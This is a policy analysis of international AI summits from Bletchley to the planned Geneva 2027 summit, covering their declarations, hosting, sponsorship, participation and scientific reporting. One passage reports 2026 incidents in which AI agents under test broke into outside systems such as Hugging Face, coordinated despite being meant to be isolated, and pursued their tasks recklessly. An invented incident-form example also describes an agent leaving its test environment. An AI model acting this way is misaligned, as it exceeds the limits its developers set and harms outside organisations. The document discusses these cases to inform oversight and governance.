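| Severe risks | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | None named; praise for the earlier summits' work on safety | None named; "potential security aspects" need more study |
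| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Absent | Absent |
| Present-day harms | Bias, privacy, human rights, deceptive content | Information integrity, work, market concentration, environment, human rights | Energy use and the need for new skills; nothing on bias, privacy or human rights |
| What governments say they will do about risk | Identify shared risks and build policies to match | Keep addressing risks to information integrity; continue work on transparency | "Recognize the importance" of security and of voluntary measures led by industry |
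| References to "AI safety", as Singh and colleagues count them | 15 | 6 | 0 |

The bottom row is only a rough guide, because a government can repeat a word without promising anything. The count of 15 for "safety" in the Bletchley text probably includes headings, since the word occurs 12 times in the body. The contrast in substance is clearer, as the words "risk" and "harm" never appear in the declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs published. Governments also named none of the dangers that eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) listed, "from misinformation and surveillance" to new pathogens, though news reports could give a different impression. The eNCA report described the declaration's tone on these dangers as cautious.

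Small changes of name point the same way. India's working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing systems, and the declaration recognises a similar-sounding "Trusted AI Commons". Some of the safety work therefore probably survived under another label. A later host who wants to build on it would do well to look at the tools themselves, because the declaration barely explains their purpose.

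Safety researchers strongly criticised the Paris summit. When a draft of the statement leaked, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, called its silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The final text was identical to the leaked one. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments had the text three days before the summit opened, so they also had a chance to object. Axios's *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported that Yoshua Bengio, who had led the scientific report, said that, given the science, leaders should take major risks much more seriously and that "the summit missed this opportunity".

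Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also complained of a missed opportunity, but his support is less independent. In Anthropic's statement, he asked for more attention to AI's risks, but also to "the need for democracies to keep the lead", which would suit an American developer.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended the Paris summit, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025) that organisations had to hold their presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and that discussion of the scientific report took place in a back room. He also found talk of *current* harms "notably muted". President Macron, meanwhile, announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted on leaving existential risk out of the summit statement,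 so the French organisers may not have chosen all of its omissions.

Some reactions to the change were positive. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, told Axios that the right people were having the right conversations, whatever the official results. An analysis published by eTrade for all called the Paris summit a success because it rebalanced attention between kinds of risk. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* welcomed the turn away from "speculative AI risks" as a chance to deal with real ones.

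If that was the bargain, campaigners against present-day harms thought a year later that they had not received their side of it. Amnesty International said the New Delhi summit had secured no concrete commitments to stop "destructive practices", and pointed to predictive policing and automated welfare, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, called the agenda "AI-industry approved" in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Russell was milder this time, telling eNCA's news agency that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that governments should turn them into binding law.

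### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The commentary that welcomed the Paris text rests on the common belief that fear of a distant catastrophe takes away concern that present victims need. *Nature* gave this belief prominent support in a 2023 editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The article *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial at length and disagrees with it.

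Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter, depending on the experiment.

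The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points in February and by 0.12 in June, though the June increase is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

One result does point towards distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after the same correction. The drop did not reappear in the larger June study, where the change was +0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

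This is good evidence of how a few headlines affect opinions over a few minutes, but years of coverage might work differently. Another experiment suggests that the public is hard to distract. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

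Survey respondents can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but governments at a summit have to divide limited time and money between them. A ministry that hires biologists to test models may have less money for people to audit welfare software. Space in a declaration is also limited, because governments have to negotiate every line. Officials could give all their time to bioweapons even if the public remained as worried about bias as before.

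No experiment has tested the distraction claim on ministers, but the summits give some indirect evidence. Bletchley's follow-up went almost entirely to frontier models, which supports the claim. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, complain that the formal results of the summits cover "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and cover labour, competition and children's safety much less. But they also acknowledge that Bletchley's emphasis on existential risk set off a heated debate about existing harms. Harris used the occasion to announce that ten foundations had committed $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

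It's also unclear whether ministers would have spent the time on discrimination if they had not spent it on frontier risks in 2023. A House of Lords committee had suggested a summit on ethical AI in 2018, but Britain did not hold it.

The claim that talk of extinction crowded out present-day harms is harder to reconcile with the later summits, held after that talk had receded. If the claim were right, present-day harms should have gained attention. In Paris they did to some extent, since the statement covers work, market concentration and the environment. In New Delhi, bias, privacy and human rights disappeared along with catastrophic risks, and the summit focused mostly on investment and access. American politics had also changed by then, so this is not a clean test. Still, it gives campaigners on present-day harms little reason to expect that they will gain the attention safety researchers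 lose.

### Causes and remedies that the two classes share

Many present-day and catastrophic harms have the same causes, although the argument over distraction rests on the assumption that they are separate. A developer under pressure from competitors releases a system whose behaviour it cannot fully predict, and people outside the company have no way to inspect it. The result may be a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice or a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Outside testing before release, protection for employees who report problems and a duty to disclose failures would help with both.

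Other remedies address only one class of harm. Securing a model's files against theft does not help someone who has lost a benefit and needs a human official to appeal to. Controls on laboratories that sell synthetic DNA address pathogen misuse but not biased hiring. Different organizations are also responsible, since a handful of companies build frontier models while thousands of employers and public agencies use automated decisions. A summit can therefore share only some of its work between the two classes of harm.

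The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She distinguishes decisive risk, where an advanced system abruptly causes a catastrophe, from accumulative risk, where smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, security failures and economic disruption weaken institutions over years. A shock that a healthier society would have survived then causes a collapse. On this view, a government that dismisses disinformation as a minor present-day problem may be overlooking a contributor to catastrophic risk.

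Her argument gives safety researchers a reason to care about present-day harms, but a host should be careful with it. Nobody knows how much erosion a society can take, and many harms may never add up to anything larger. An unfair loan decision is wrong even if it doesn't endanger civilisation. And if every harm counts as potentially existential, the category no longer helps anyone choose an agenda.

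Events in 2026 also made it harder to separate catastrophic risks from present-day harms. In July, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents had coordinated with each other although they were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests, and CNN and *The Indian Express* reported similar break-ins by models from Meta and Google.

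None of this was a catastrophe, and human error contributed. In Anthropic's cases, people had told the models that they were in a simulation, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. These cases could fairly be classed as security failures, but Anthropic's own assessment, published in September 2026, also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. That is a limited form of what the British government called loss of control in 2023, and the victims were real organisations. Delegates in Paris heard in the opening address that existential risk could be dismissed as science fiction, according to the RUSI article. A host can still put AI agents that act outside their developers' limits on the agenda without asking anyone to accept forecasts of extinction, because such behaviour is now documented.

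### Ways to cover both

Velasco and colleagues considered three possible scopes for the summits: governing advanced AI only, adding its opportunities, or adding wider AI issues, as France did. They rejected the widest because it would bring in many more companies and draw the summits into disputes like those over social media. They proposed a summit with two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of countries would discuss how to govern advanced AI, with the leading companies taking part or observing. Track 2 would be open to more countries, which would explore how advanced AI can serve the public interest. Negotiators would put most of their effort on declarations into Track 1, so a host could celebrate new medicines without weakening the text on safety.

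The memo concedes that this might create "artificial divisions" within AI governance, but argues that the special problems of advanced AI justify them. A more awkward problem is that Track 2 is mainly about benefits, so the case of the man who lost his healthcare plan has no obvious place in either track. The memo would leave many such problems to other bodies, which was Britain's answer in 2023. The tentative list for Track 1 also contains no African or Latin American country, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were all at Bletchley. An organiser could improve the design by giving present-day harms an explicit place in Track 2 and letting that track negotiate its own commitments. That would take more time, and ministers might still skip Track 2.

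Writing before New Delhi, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that covering acceleration, extreme risks and social harms in one summit would confuse the subjects, set their supporters against each other and water down the results. He wanted safety and security handled in their own channels, with technical experts closely involved. New Delhi's text bears out his fear of dilution. But it may be hard to get heads of government to take part in a specialist channel, and their participation is a summit's main advantage.

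Another way to protect a subject is to fix part of the agenda in advance and let each host add to it. Velasco and colleagues recommend a version in which the previous, current and next hosts work together as a "troika" and the Track 1 countries keep a multi-year roadmap. Under that arrangement, France could have added culture and work to the programme without being able to move the discussion of frontier risks to a hotel.

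Governments host summits partly to promote their own priorities, and the memo warns that too much rigidity could put countries off. It therefore leaves hosts with "final authority over their summit's deliverables". This weakens the protection considerably, because a host could hold the required session on severe risks and still leave the subject out of the declaration. A stronger rule would also set a minimum output, such as a paragraph in every declaration on what has changed since the last summit for each class of harm, and leave everything else to the host.

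In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that people worried about AI's near-term effects and people worried about its long-term effects could support some of the same policies. They drew on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, one resident may want a lower speed limit to save children's lives and another because she hates the noise, and the council can lower the limit without deciding who is right.

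Such agreements can break down when a decision depends on each side's reasons for agreeing. The two residents will disagree as soon as someone proposes quieter cars with no speed limit. In AI policy, a campaigner against discrimination and a researcher on bioweapons may both want "testing", then find that the budget covers only one kind. Governments can also avoid disagreement by choosing wording too vague to commit anyone, and New Delhi's "appropriate policy frameworks" may be an example. For the approach to work, the measure has to be specific enough that both sides could tell whether a government had carried it out.

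### Incident reporting as a worked example

A duty to report AI incidents is a good candidate for a policy that rights groups and safety researchers can both support without accepting each other's view of the future. Rights groups want it because victims rarely learn that an algorithm was involved, let alone that others have had the same experience. Safety researchers want warning of dangerous behaviour while the damage is still small.

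In her speech criticising Bletchley's scope, Harris announced measures that included a national programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals and a duty on developers to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order behind both in January 2025. The two measures are a precedent of sorts because they show that one government could address present-day harms and catastrophic risks at once, though Harris presented them as separate schemes.

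A single form could cover both, as these two invented cases illustrate:

| Question on the form | A hospital tool sends patients home wrongly | An AI agent leaves its test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | The hospital, a nurse or a patient | The developer, or the owner of the system it entered |
| What did the system do? | Ranked urgent cases as minor | Used a connection it was not supposed to have |
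| Who was affected? | 40 patients, most of them elderly | One outside company; no lasting damage |
| Which safeguard failed? | Nobody had tested the tool on older patients | Nobody had checked the network settings |
| Who needs to know quickly? | Other hospitals using the tool | Other developers running similar tests |

The definition of an incident could leave out some present-day harms or some catastrophic risks. Most wrongful benefit decisions would be excluded if it covers only deaths or very large financial losses, and a dangerous near miss in a laboratory would be excluded if it requires actual harm. The EU's AI Act has the second problem. Its definition of a serious incident covers a wide range of harms, including serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, but the harm must have occurred.

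A summit declaration could therefore require a report whenever an AI system in use seriously harms someone's health, livelihood or rights, or when a system acts outside the limits its developer set, even if nobody is hurt. It would also need to name the body that receives the reports and set a deadline for sending them. Governments could keep security details confidential for a time and publish the rest, so that a company could not use one sensitive paragraph to withhold a whole report.

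Companies might object that such a duty would punish honest developers, because those that look hard for problems will report more of them. Aviation authorities have dealt with a similar worry by protecting people who report their own mistakes, and a summit host could propose the same for near misses. Extending that protection to cases with victims would be harder to defend, because the victims may need the report to claim compensation.

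Reporting would still miss some of the worst problems, both present-day and catastrophic. A woman rejected by a hiring system sees only her own rejection, and the discrimination may show up only when someone audits thousands of decisions. If the first serious failure of a very capable system is a catastrophe, the report will come too late to help. Governments would need audits of hiring systems and pre-release testing of very capable systems.

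## Choosing the host, the money and the guests

The host government alone picks the themes, raises the money and sends the invitations, all before a declaration is drafted. Anyone who wants to influence the declaration at that stage has to persuade only the host, but a few months later, when a draft is circulating, they have to persuade dozens of governments. No treaty sets out how the host must make these choices. A company that suggests a speaker or offers to pay for a venue breaks no rule and usually leaves no public record.

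The summit series also has no secretariat and no transparent way of choosing the next host, according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026). So it is unclear who will follow Switzerland. In February, Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) described the United Arab Emirates as set to host in 2028. In April, Hickok and colleagues wrote that the Emirates had also announced they would co-host in 2027, which nobody had confirmed. In May, Swiss officials said only that the Emirates and Japan were both interested in hosting, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). A rights group that wants to influence the 2028 agenda doesn't yet know which government to approach, which is less of a problem for a company with lobbyists in both capitals.

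### Hosts that court investors

France and India both used their summits to attract investment. The announced totals were €109 billion in private money for France and more than $200 billion for India. Jeni Tennison, who runs the British campaign group Connected by Data, wrote in the Deccan Herald that governments and philanthropists in Paris put together €400 million over five years for AI in the public interest, through a foundation called Current AI. France's private total was about 270 times that amount.

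These are announcements of planned spending, and companies may have made some of the plans before the summit. They can still put the host in a difficult position. Suppose a developer is considering a data centre in the host country, and the prime minister hopes to announce it on the opening day. The prime minister's office must also decide whether the draft declaration should include a paragraph on outside testing, which the developer dislikes. Even if the company makes no threat, an official who has spent a year on the announcement can see what might put it at risk, and may leave the paragraph out.

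Nobody has measured how strong this effect is. Electricity, land, tax and customers probably matter far more to a company choosing a site than a sentence in a non-binding text, and many investors in data centres do not build frontier models. Pressure from the United States may explain the omission of existential risk in Paris at least as well as Macron's search for investors does. But the conflict of interest is still real, and it is easy to reduce. A host can give the declaration and the investment deals to different officials, and announce the deals on another date so that a company can't spoil the summit by pulling out.

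### Four decisions and fifteen options

In their memo, Velasco and colleagues compare ways to make these choices less dependent on one government.

| Decision | Option | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts | Fixed rotation among core countries | Everyone knows the order | A country's turn may come when it isn't ready |
| | Bidding, followed by a vote | The winner has the money and the will | Favours rich countries; may cause quarrels |
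| | Rotation among regions | Wider representation | Resources differ greatly between regions |
| | Two or more joint hosts | Shared costs and some continuity | Deadlock if the hosts disagree |
| Who runs the office | The host, with a small working group | Cheap and quick to adapt | Records and experience get lost |
| | A small standing team alongside the host | Some institutional memory | Needs steady funding |
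| | A permanent independent secretariat | Most continuity; can resist powerful participants | Expensive; whoever houses it may influence it |
| Who attends | Whomever the host invites | Fast, and suited to the agenda | Inconsistent; can look like favouritism |
| | Countries that meet fixed criteria | Focused talks and a clear way to join | A few powerful states may dominate |
| | Core members plus the host's guests | Continuity with some fresh voices | Friction between members and guests |
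| | All countries | Broad legitimacy | Slow decisions and weaker texts |
| Who sets the agenda | The host | Clear responsibility | Topics change every year |
| | Parallel groups, such as business and civil society | More voices and expertise | Costly; groups may work in isolation |
| | Three successive hosts with a shared 18-month plan | Predictable | The largest of the three may dominate |
| | An international steering committee | A long-term view | Political disputes; capture by particular interests |

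Velasco and colleagues would rotate the summit among regions and let countries within a region bid for it, with the host chosen two years ahead. A small standing team would keep the records and contacts. The troika of previous, current and next hosts would plan together, and a committee drawn from the core countries would update the roadmap. They also propose the two-track summit, with the core countries attending the first, or core, track.

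Most of this would make capture harder. A company that wins over one host gains less if two other governments are helping to plan, and a standing team would remember which promises a new host had quietly dropped. But bidding could make capture easier, because a country that wants to win has a reason to find sponsors early, so the bid should state who is paying.

A bigger flaw in the hosting rule is that only core countries could bid. Switzerland, which is about to host the fifth summit, is not on the memo's tentative list of core countries, so the rule would have barred it. Yet Velasco and colleagues say that host selection should favour neutral venues. Regional rotation would also skip Africa and Latin America, since neither has a country on the list. The easiest repair is to let any country attending the summit make a bid, and to give the vote to a wider group than the core.

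A small team is a better choice than a permanent secretariat for now. A secretariat needs an agreement on funding and location, and the location matters politically. China does not belong to the OECD, for example, so it might not trust a secretariat based there. Even a team of five would need some of the same protections, such as public funding and a ban on secondments from AI companies.

### Should companies sit in the core group?

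The memo also proposes admitting the leading AI companies to the core track, as observers if only countries could be members. Google DeepMind would presumably get one of these places. Two of the memo's co-authors work there, including Don Wallace, who works on policy. A note in the memo says that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation, so outsiders can't tell whether either of them argued for this one. Their employer's interest is a reason to examine the proposal closely, though there are good arguments for it.

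The usual reasons for inviting companies apply here, since they know their models and control access to them. They may also be more willing to carry out an agreement they helped to make. Excluding them might not reduce their influence much, because they would still phone the sherpas, and other delegates would not hear those calls.

However, governments would negotiate the declaration in the core track, and the proposal reserves places there for companies but no other outsiders. Unions and rights groups would have no one present to respond to the companies. Inviting "leading" companies would also favour today's largest developers over smaller rivals. Ministers might hesitate to discuss compulsory rules in front of the companies that would have to obey them, particularly if those companies were planning data centres in the ministers' own countries.

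Whether a company is a member or an observer matters a lot in practice, because core members would form the committee that runs the summits, which could propose other countries to invite. Velasco and colleagues reserve the core agenda for countries, but a company with full membership could still ask for a seat on the committee. Observer status is safer, provided the rules require observers to leave when governments discuss imposing duties on them. The host could give the same status to some civil society groups and independent scientists. Ministers could then still question the companies, and would also hear from people with other interests.

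### Who was in the room

Britain invited 27 other countries and the EU to Bletchley. All of them attended the first day and endorsed the declaration. A smaller group of leaders met on the second day and produced the statement on testing new models. That statement, the summit's most practical agreement, lists ten AI developers but only ten of the 28 countries behind the declaration. Seoul kept the two-part format, with the leaders meeting online.

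A few civil society groups sat with ministers and chief executives at Bletchley. Some of them complained afterwards, in a joint statement, that the summit had treated a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI. Tennison, who dislikes closed summits, calls it "undoubtedly an exclusive affair" but thinks these groups visibly influenced the chair's summary. She also thinks no later summit has come as close to firm requirements on technology companies, or to bringing AI's advocates face to face with its critics. The chair's summary was easier to influence than the declaration, though, because the host could write it without every government's agreement.

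The Paris summit was larger, with over 1,000 participants (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*). France set up a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government. Hickok and colleagues found that these bodies had "variable impact" and that their members had only restricted access to the main summit.

The New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants and was the first that people could attend without an invitation. India put civil society sessions on the official programme, and also held working groups and approved events beforehand. Hickok and colleagues, who helped run a side event that drew over 400 experts, credit India with widening access. But the organisers did not admit civil society on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and company executives attended.

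The summit's dates kept other people away. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, pointed out the clash with Chinese Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. Tennison adds that organisers brought in students to raise attendance and asked women to join panels at the last minute.

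New Delhi had thousands of times as many participants as Bletchley, but its declaration has nothing on bias, privacy or human rights. Most participants had little chance to change that, because governments had an almost final text the week before the summit. One union official who sees an early draft and can ask for a sentence to be added may have more influence than all the students who attend. This does not show that small summits are better for the public, since Bletchley gave places to ten companies but not to most governments.

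Three questions help to judge a group's influence: when did it first see the draft, were its people in the room with ministers, and did anything change after they spoke? Side events do badly on all three, even when the discussion is excellent. Alanoca and Okolo describe them as increasingly formal meeting places for people interested in AI ethics and safety who have no place on the main programme. One example is the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS), which began in Paris. A host can too easily count such events as participation without sending anyone to take notes.

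### What a host can do about access

A host can publish its criteria for invitations before it sends them, and the guest list afterwards, with each person's employers. Readers could then see whether a country's "academic" guest also works for an AI developer. Some security officials will need to stay anonymous, but that doesn't justify withholding the other guests' names.

GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) lists all 42 participants in an early consultation for the Geneva summit, an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April 2026 that two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate. Participants came from Amazon's cloud business AWS, the chip maker NVIDIA and several universities, among others. No trade union appears among the listed affiliations. The organisers also received 55 written submissions through an online form, and most of the senders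 are publicly identified.

But they did not attribute comments to anyone, so outsiders cannot trace a proposal to its source. One recommendation is that Switzerland acquire more certified computing power for sensitive work, using the kind of chips NVIDIA sells. The idea may have come from a hospital or a bank, and Switzerland may well need the chips. A host could keep individual names confidential and still record whether a proposal came from industry, universities or civil society.

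Sponsorship needs its own rules. AI for Good, an annual event in Geneva run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, sells diamond, gold and silver sponsorships. ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026) describes a paid entry model in which government delegations, UN agencies, civil society delegations and people under 18 still get in free. Charging those who can pay so that others can attend free is sensible. Still, Alanoca and Okolo report that almost half of the speakers at the 2025 event came from technology companies. They don't show that sponsorship caused this, and companies might also have dominated the programme of a free event.

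An intergovernmental summit should be stricter, because its text directly concerns the sponsors. The simplest rule is to take no money from any company that the declaration or the pledges would cover. A flat ban might leave hosting to rich countries, so a host that can't afford to refuse the money could pool contributions, cap each one, publish the amounts and offer no speaking slot in return. Joint hosting would also help, because a wealthier partner could pay the share that a sponsor would have covered.

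More than 65 people from five regions met online on 6 May 2026 to discuss the Geneva summit, at a meeting co-hosted by the Swiss communications office. Their most consistent request was for travel money, Global Network Initiative reports. Participants said that governments refuse visas, flights are expensive, and the groups that know most about AI's effects often can't afford cities like Geneva. They also asked for translation, help with visas, and remote access across time zones. Whoever awards the travel grants should be independent of sponsors, because a company that pays for flights could choose people sympathetic to it. Organizers can also check the date against religious and national holidays at no cost.

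Participants also wanted a formal role in setting the agenda and to be told how their suggestions affected decisions. This would probably do more for civil society than any number of extra tickets. But Velasco and colleagues warn that a steering committee is ineffective if its non-governmental members are tokens. A host can guard against tokenism by publishing the proposals it receives and giving a short reason for each one it rejects, or for each group of similar ones if there are hundreds.

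Civil society groups have their own causes and funders, so they are not a substitute for the public. In 2023 the People's Panel on AI brought together 11 members of the public to attend and discuss events at the AI Fringe, a separate programme held alongside the Bletchley summit. They then gave their verdict on AI and made recommendations. Eleven people are too few to represent a country statistically. Tennison describes them as representative, but she is not a neutral judge because her organisation ran the project.

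A panel like this is useful in a different way, because its members have no product to sell or grant to renew, and experts who explain proposals to them can't rely on jargon. The organisers can still steer the result by choosing which experts it hears. Recommendations that arrive in summit week come after officials have settled the text, so a host could convene the panel six months earlier and ask it a narrow question, such as what people should be told when an AI system helps to decide their benefits. The host should also promise to reply in writing.

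### Geneva 2027 as a worked example

Switzerland has given itself more time than most hosts. Its government, the Federal Council, declared its interest two years ahead in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). It prepared its plans with India, the preceding host, so two of the three partners in the memo's scheme were already cooperating without any formal rule. Switzerland was confirmed as host only in February 2026, in New Delhi, 16 months before the event.

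The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities for the summit: using AI for prosperity and progress, and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. The government appointed as its delegate Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who led CERN, the large international physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Choosing her avoids the conflict of interest of having someone from an AI company in charge. The environment and communications department, under minister Albert Rösti, leads the preparations with the foreign and economic departments, and Gianotti coordinates them.

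Switzerland has changed how it plans to fund the summit. In June 2025 the government expected no additional cost to the state because existing budgets, third parties and sponsors would provide the money. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), published that January, the existing budget "covers the costs" and outside contributions supplement it. This strengthens Switzerland's position, because a host that can pay its own bills can turn down a sponsor. In August the government estimated that the main event would cost nearly CHF 6 million, so a gift of CHF 1 million would equal about a sixth of the cost.

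The government also barred sponsors from influencing the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes, as ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports. This is a good principle, but outsiders can't check whether it is followed without knowing the sponsors' names and the amounts they gave. It also covers influence through money but may miss influence through partnership.

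The association digitalswitzerland, which promotes Switzerland's digital economy on behalf of its members, hopes both to gather resources for the Geneva summit and to influence its content. Its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* (2026) describes the association as an official partner of the summit and sets out plans for a large side event there. Its earlier presentation, *AI Action Plan for Switzerland* (2025), lists mobilising "contributions & resources for Geneva 2027" among its tasks. The association has also written of "shaping an impactful agenda" for the summit. It has stated these aims openly, and nothing shows that it has changed the official agenda. The government could clarify the association's role by publishing what an official partner is entitled to do.

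Rösti also has an interest in attracting investors. At the association's forum in September, he said the summit's most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He assigned the innovation half of the theme mainly to Swiss business and research, and the trust half to the state. The business audience may have influenced what he said, but his department is also leading the preparations, which creates the same conflict that France and India faced. Switzerland still has time to separate promoting investment from preparing the summit.

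The main route for outsiders is "Road to Geneva", a series of events and consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Two early events leaned towards business: the digitalswitzerland forum and a two-day meeting in Lausanne for companies, start-ups, researchers and investors, described in ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Two events are too few to judge the series by, and the communications office had already met civil society online in May, when its officials said that the format, date and scope were still open. By mid-August the government had fixed the date and both priorities, so participants in later consultations can add detail to the priorities but will find it harder to replace them.

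| Decision | Announced by autumn 2026 | What outsiders would need in order to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Two broad priorities, with room for new developments | Which risks will get official sessions and a place in the declaration |
| Money | Nearly CHF 6 million for the main event; sponsors may not influence content | Names of sponsors, amounts, and what they receive |
| Guests | Governments, international organisations, academia, business and civil society | Invitation criteria, places for each group, and who may attend the leaders' sessions |
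| Consultation | Road to Geneva events | How suggestions reach the people who write the agenda |
| Access for poorer countries | A stated priority | A travel fund, visa help and remote participation |

The communications office's page of 14 August gives none of the details in the right-hand column, although the government says it will add information to the summit's website over time. Some signs are encouraging. Late June avoids both Lunar New Year and Ramadan. PAIRS and AI for Good are to take place alongside the summit, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, so a researcher with money for only one flight could attend all three.

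At a UN meeting in July, Rösti spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chairs this year. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he asked for AI governance firmly anchored in human rights and for processes that truly include groups outside government, and said the UN should lead by example in its own practices. Switzerland could meet the same standard by publishing its invitation criteria and sponsorship terms before it sends the first invitations.

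## Supplying the scientific evidence

Delegates who negotiate a declaration disagree about facts as well as values. Suppose one government wants a paragraph on AI models that could help a novice make a pathogen, and another thinks the danger is exaggerated. A report that both trust may bring them closer to agreement if they differ over what the models can do, but it won't if they differ over how much danger is worth accepting for faster medical research. Without agreed facts, it is hard to tell which kind of disagreement they have.

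Few delegations can check the facts themselves. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, states that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Companies hold much of the evidence and have incentives not to share it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). It also states that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Governments learned of those results largely from what the developers chose to publish.

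An account of the evidence can be slanted without anyone falsifying anything. An author who shortens "could not rule out" to "found" presents a gap in the evidence as a finding, and a company reviewer can make a warning easy to miss by getting it moved to an annex. The choice of chapters probably matters more, because delegates are less likely to discuss a harm that has no chapter. Funders can influence the account even earlier, when they choose the people who select the chapters.

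### Making the International AI Safety Report

The main sources on how Yoshua Bengio's team produces the report that governments requested at Bletchley are the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out principles for the first report, a procurement notice titled Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), and the 2026 edition itself. Together they show these steps:

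1. A British minister appoints the chair. For the 2026 edition, the minister extended Bengio's term by 12 months.
2. The chair settles the scope and picks the writers and senior advisers. The 2026 team has more than 30 writers, mostly from universities, research institutes and think tanks.
3. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, employs and pays them under a £720,000 contract with the British government.
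4. Outside specialists review early drafts.
5. A combined draft goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, which has nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Senior advisers, companies and civil society groups also review it.
6. The writers and the chair decide which comments to accept. Under the 2024 procedures, the chair has the final say on content and wording.
7. Panel members who still disagree can have their view recorded in a footnote or appendix.

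The British government pays for the report but has no formal say over its text. Its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat's work with Mila, and the UK government (2025) has agreed to keep providing a secretariat until the report has a permanent international home. The government awarded Mila its contract without competition so that the writers would answer directly to the chair. This protects the writers from officials' influence but makes the report depend heavily on one person's judgement.

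Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 draft of the Safety Report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. About 30 organisations are listed under civil society. One of them is NASSCOM, India's technology industry trade association, and none is a trade union. The 2024 procedures don't require anyone to publish the comments, so outsiders can't see what a company asked for. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes reviewers' comments along with its authors' answers, and the Safety Report could do the same.

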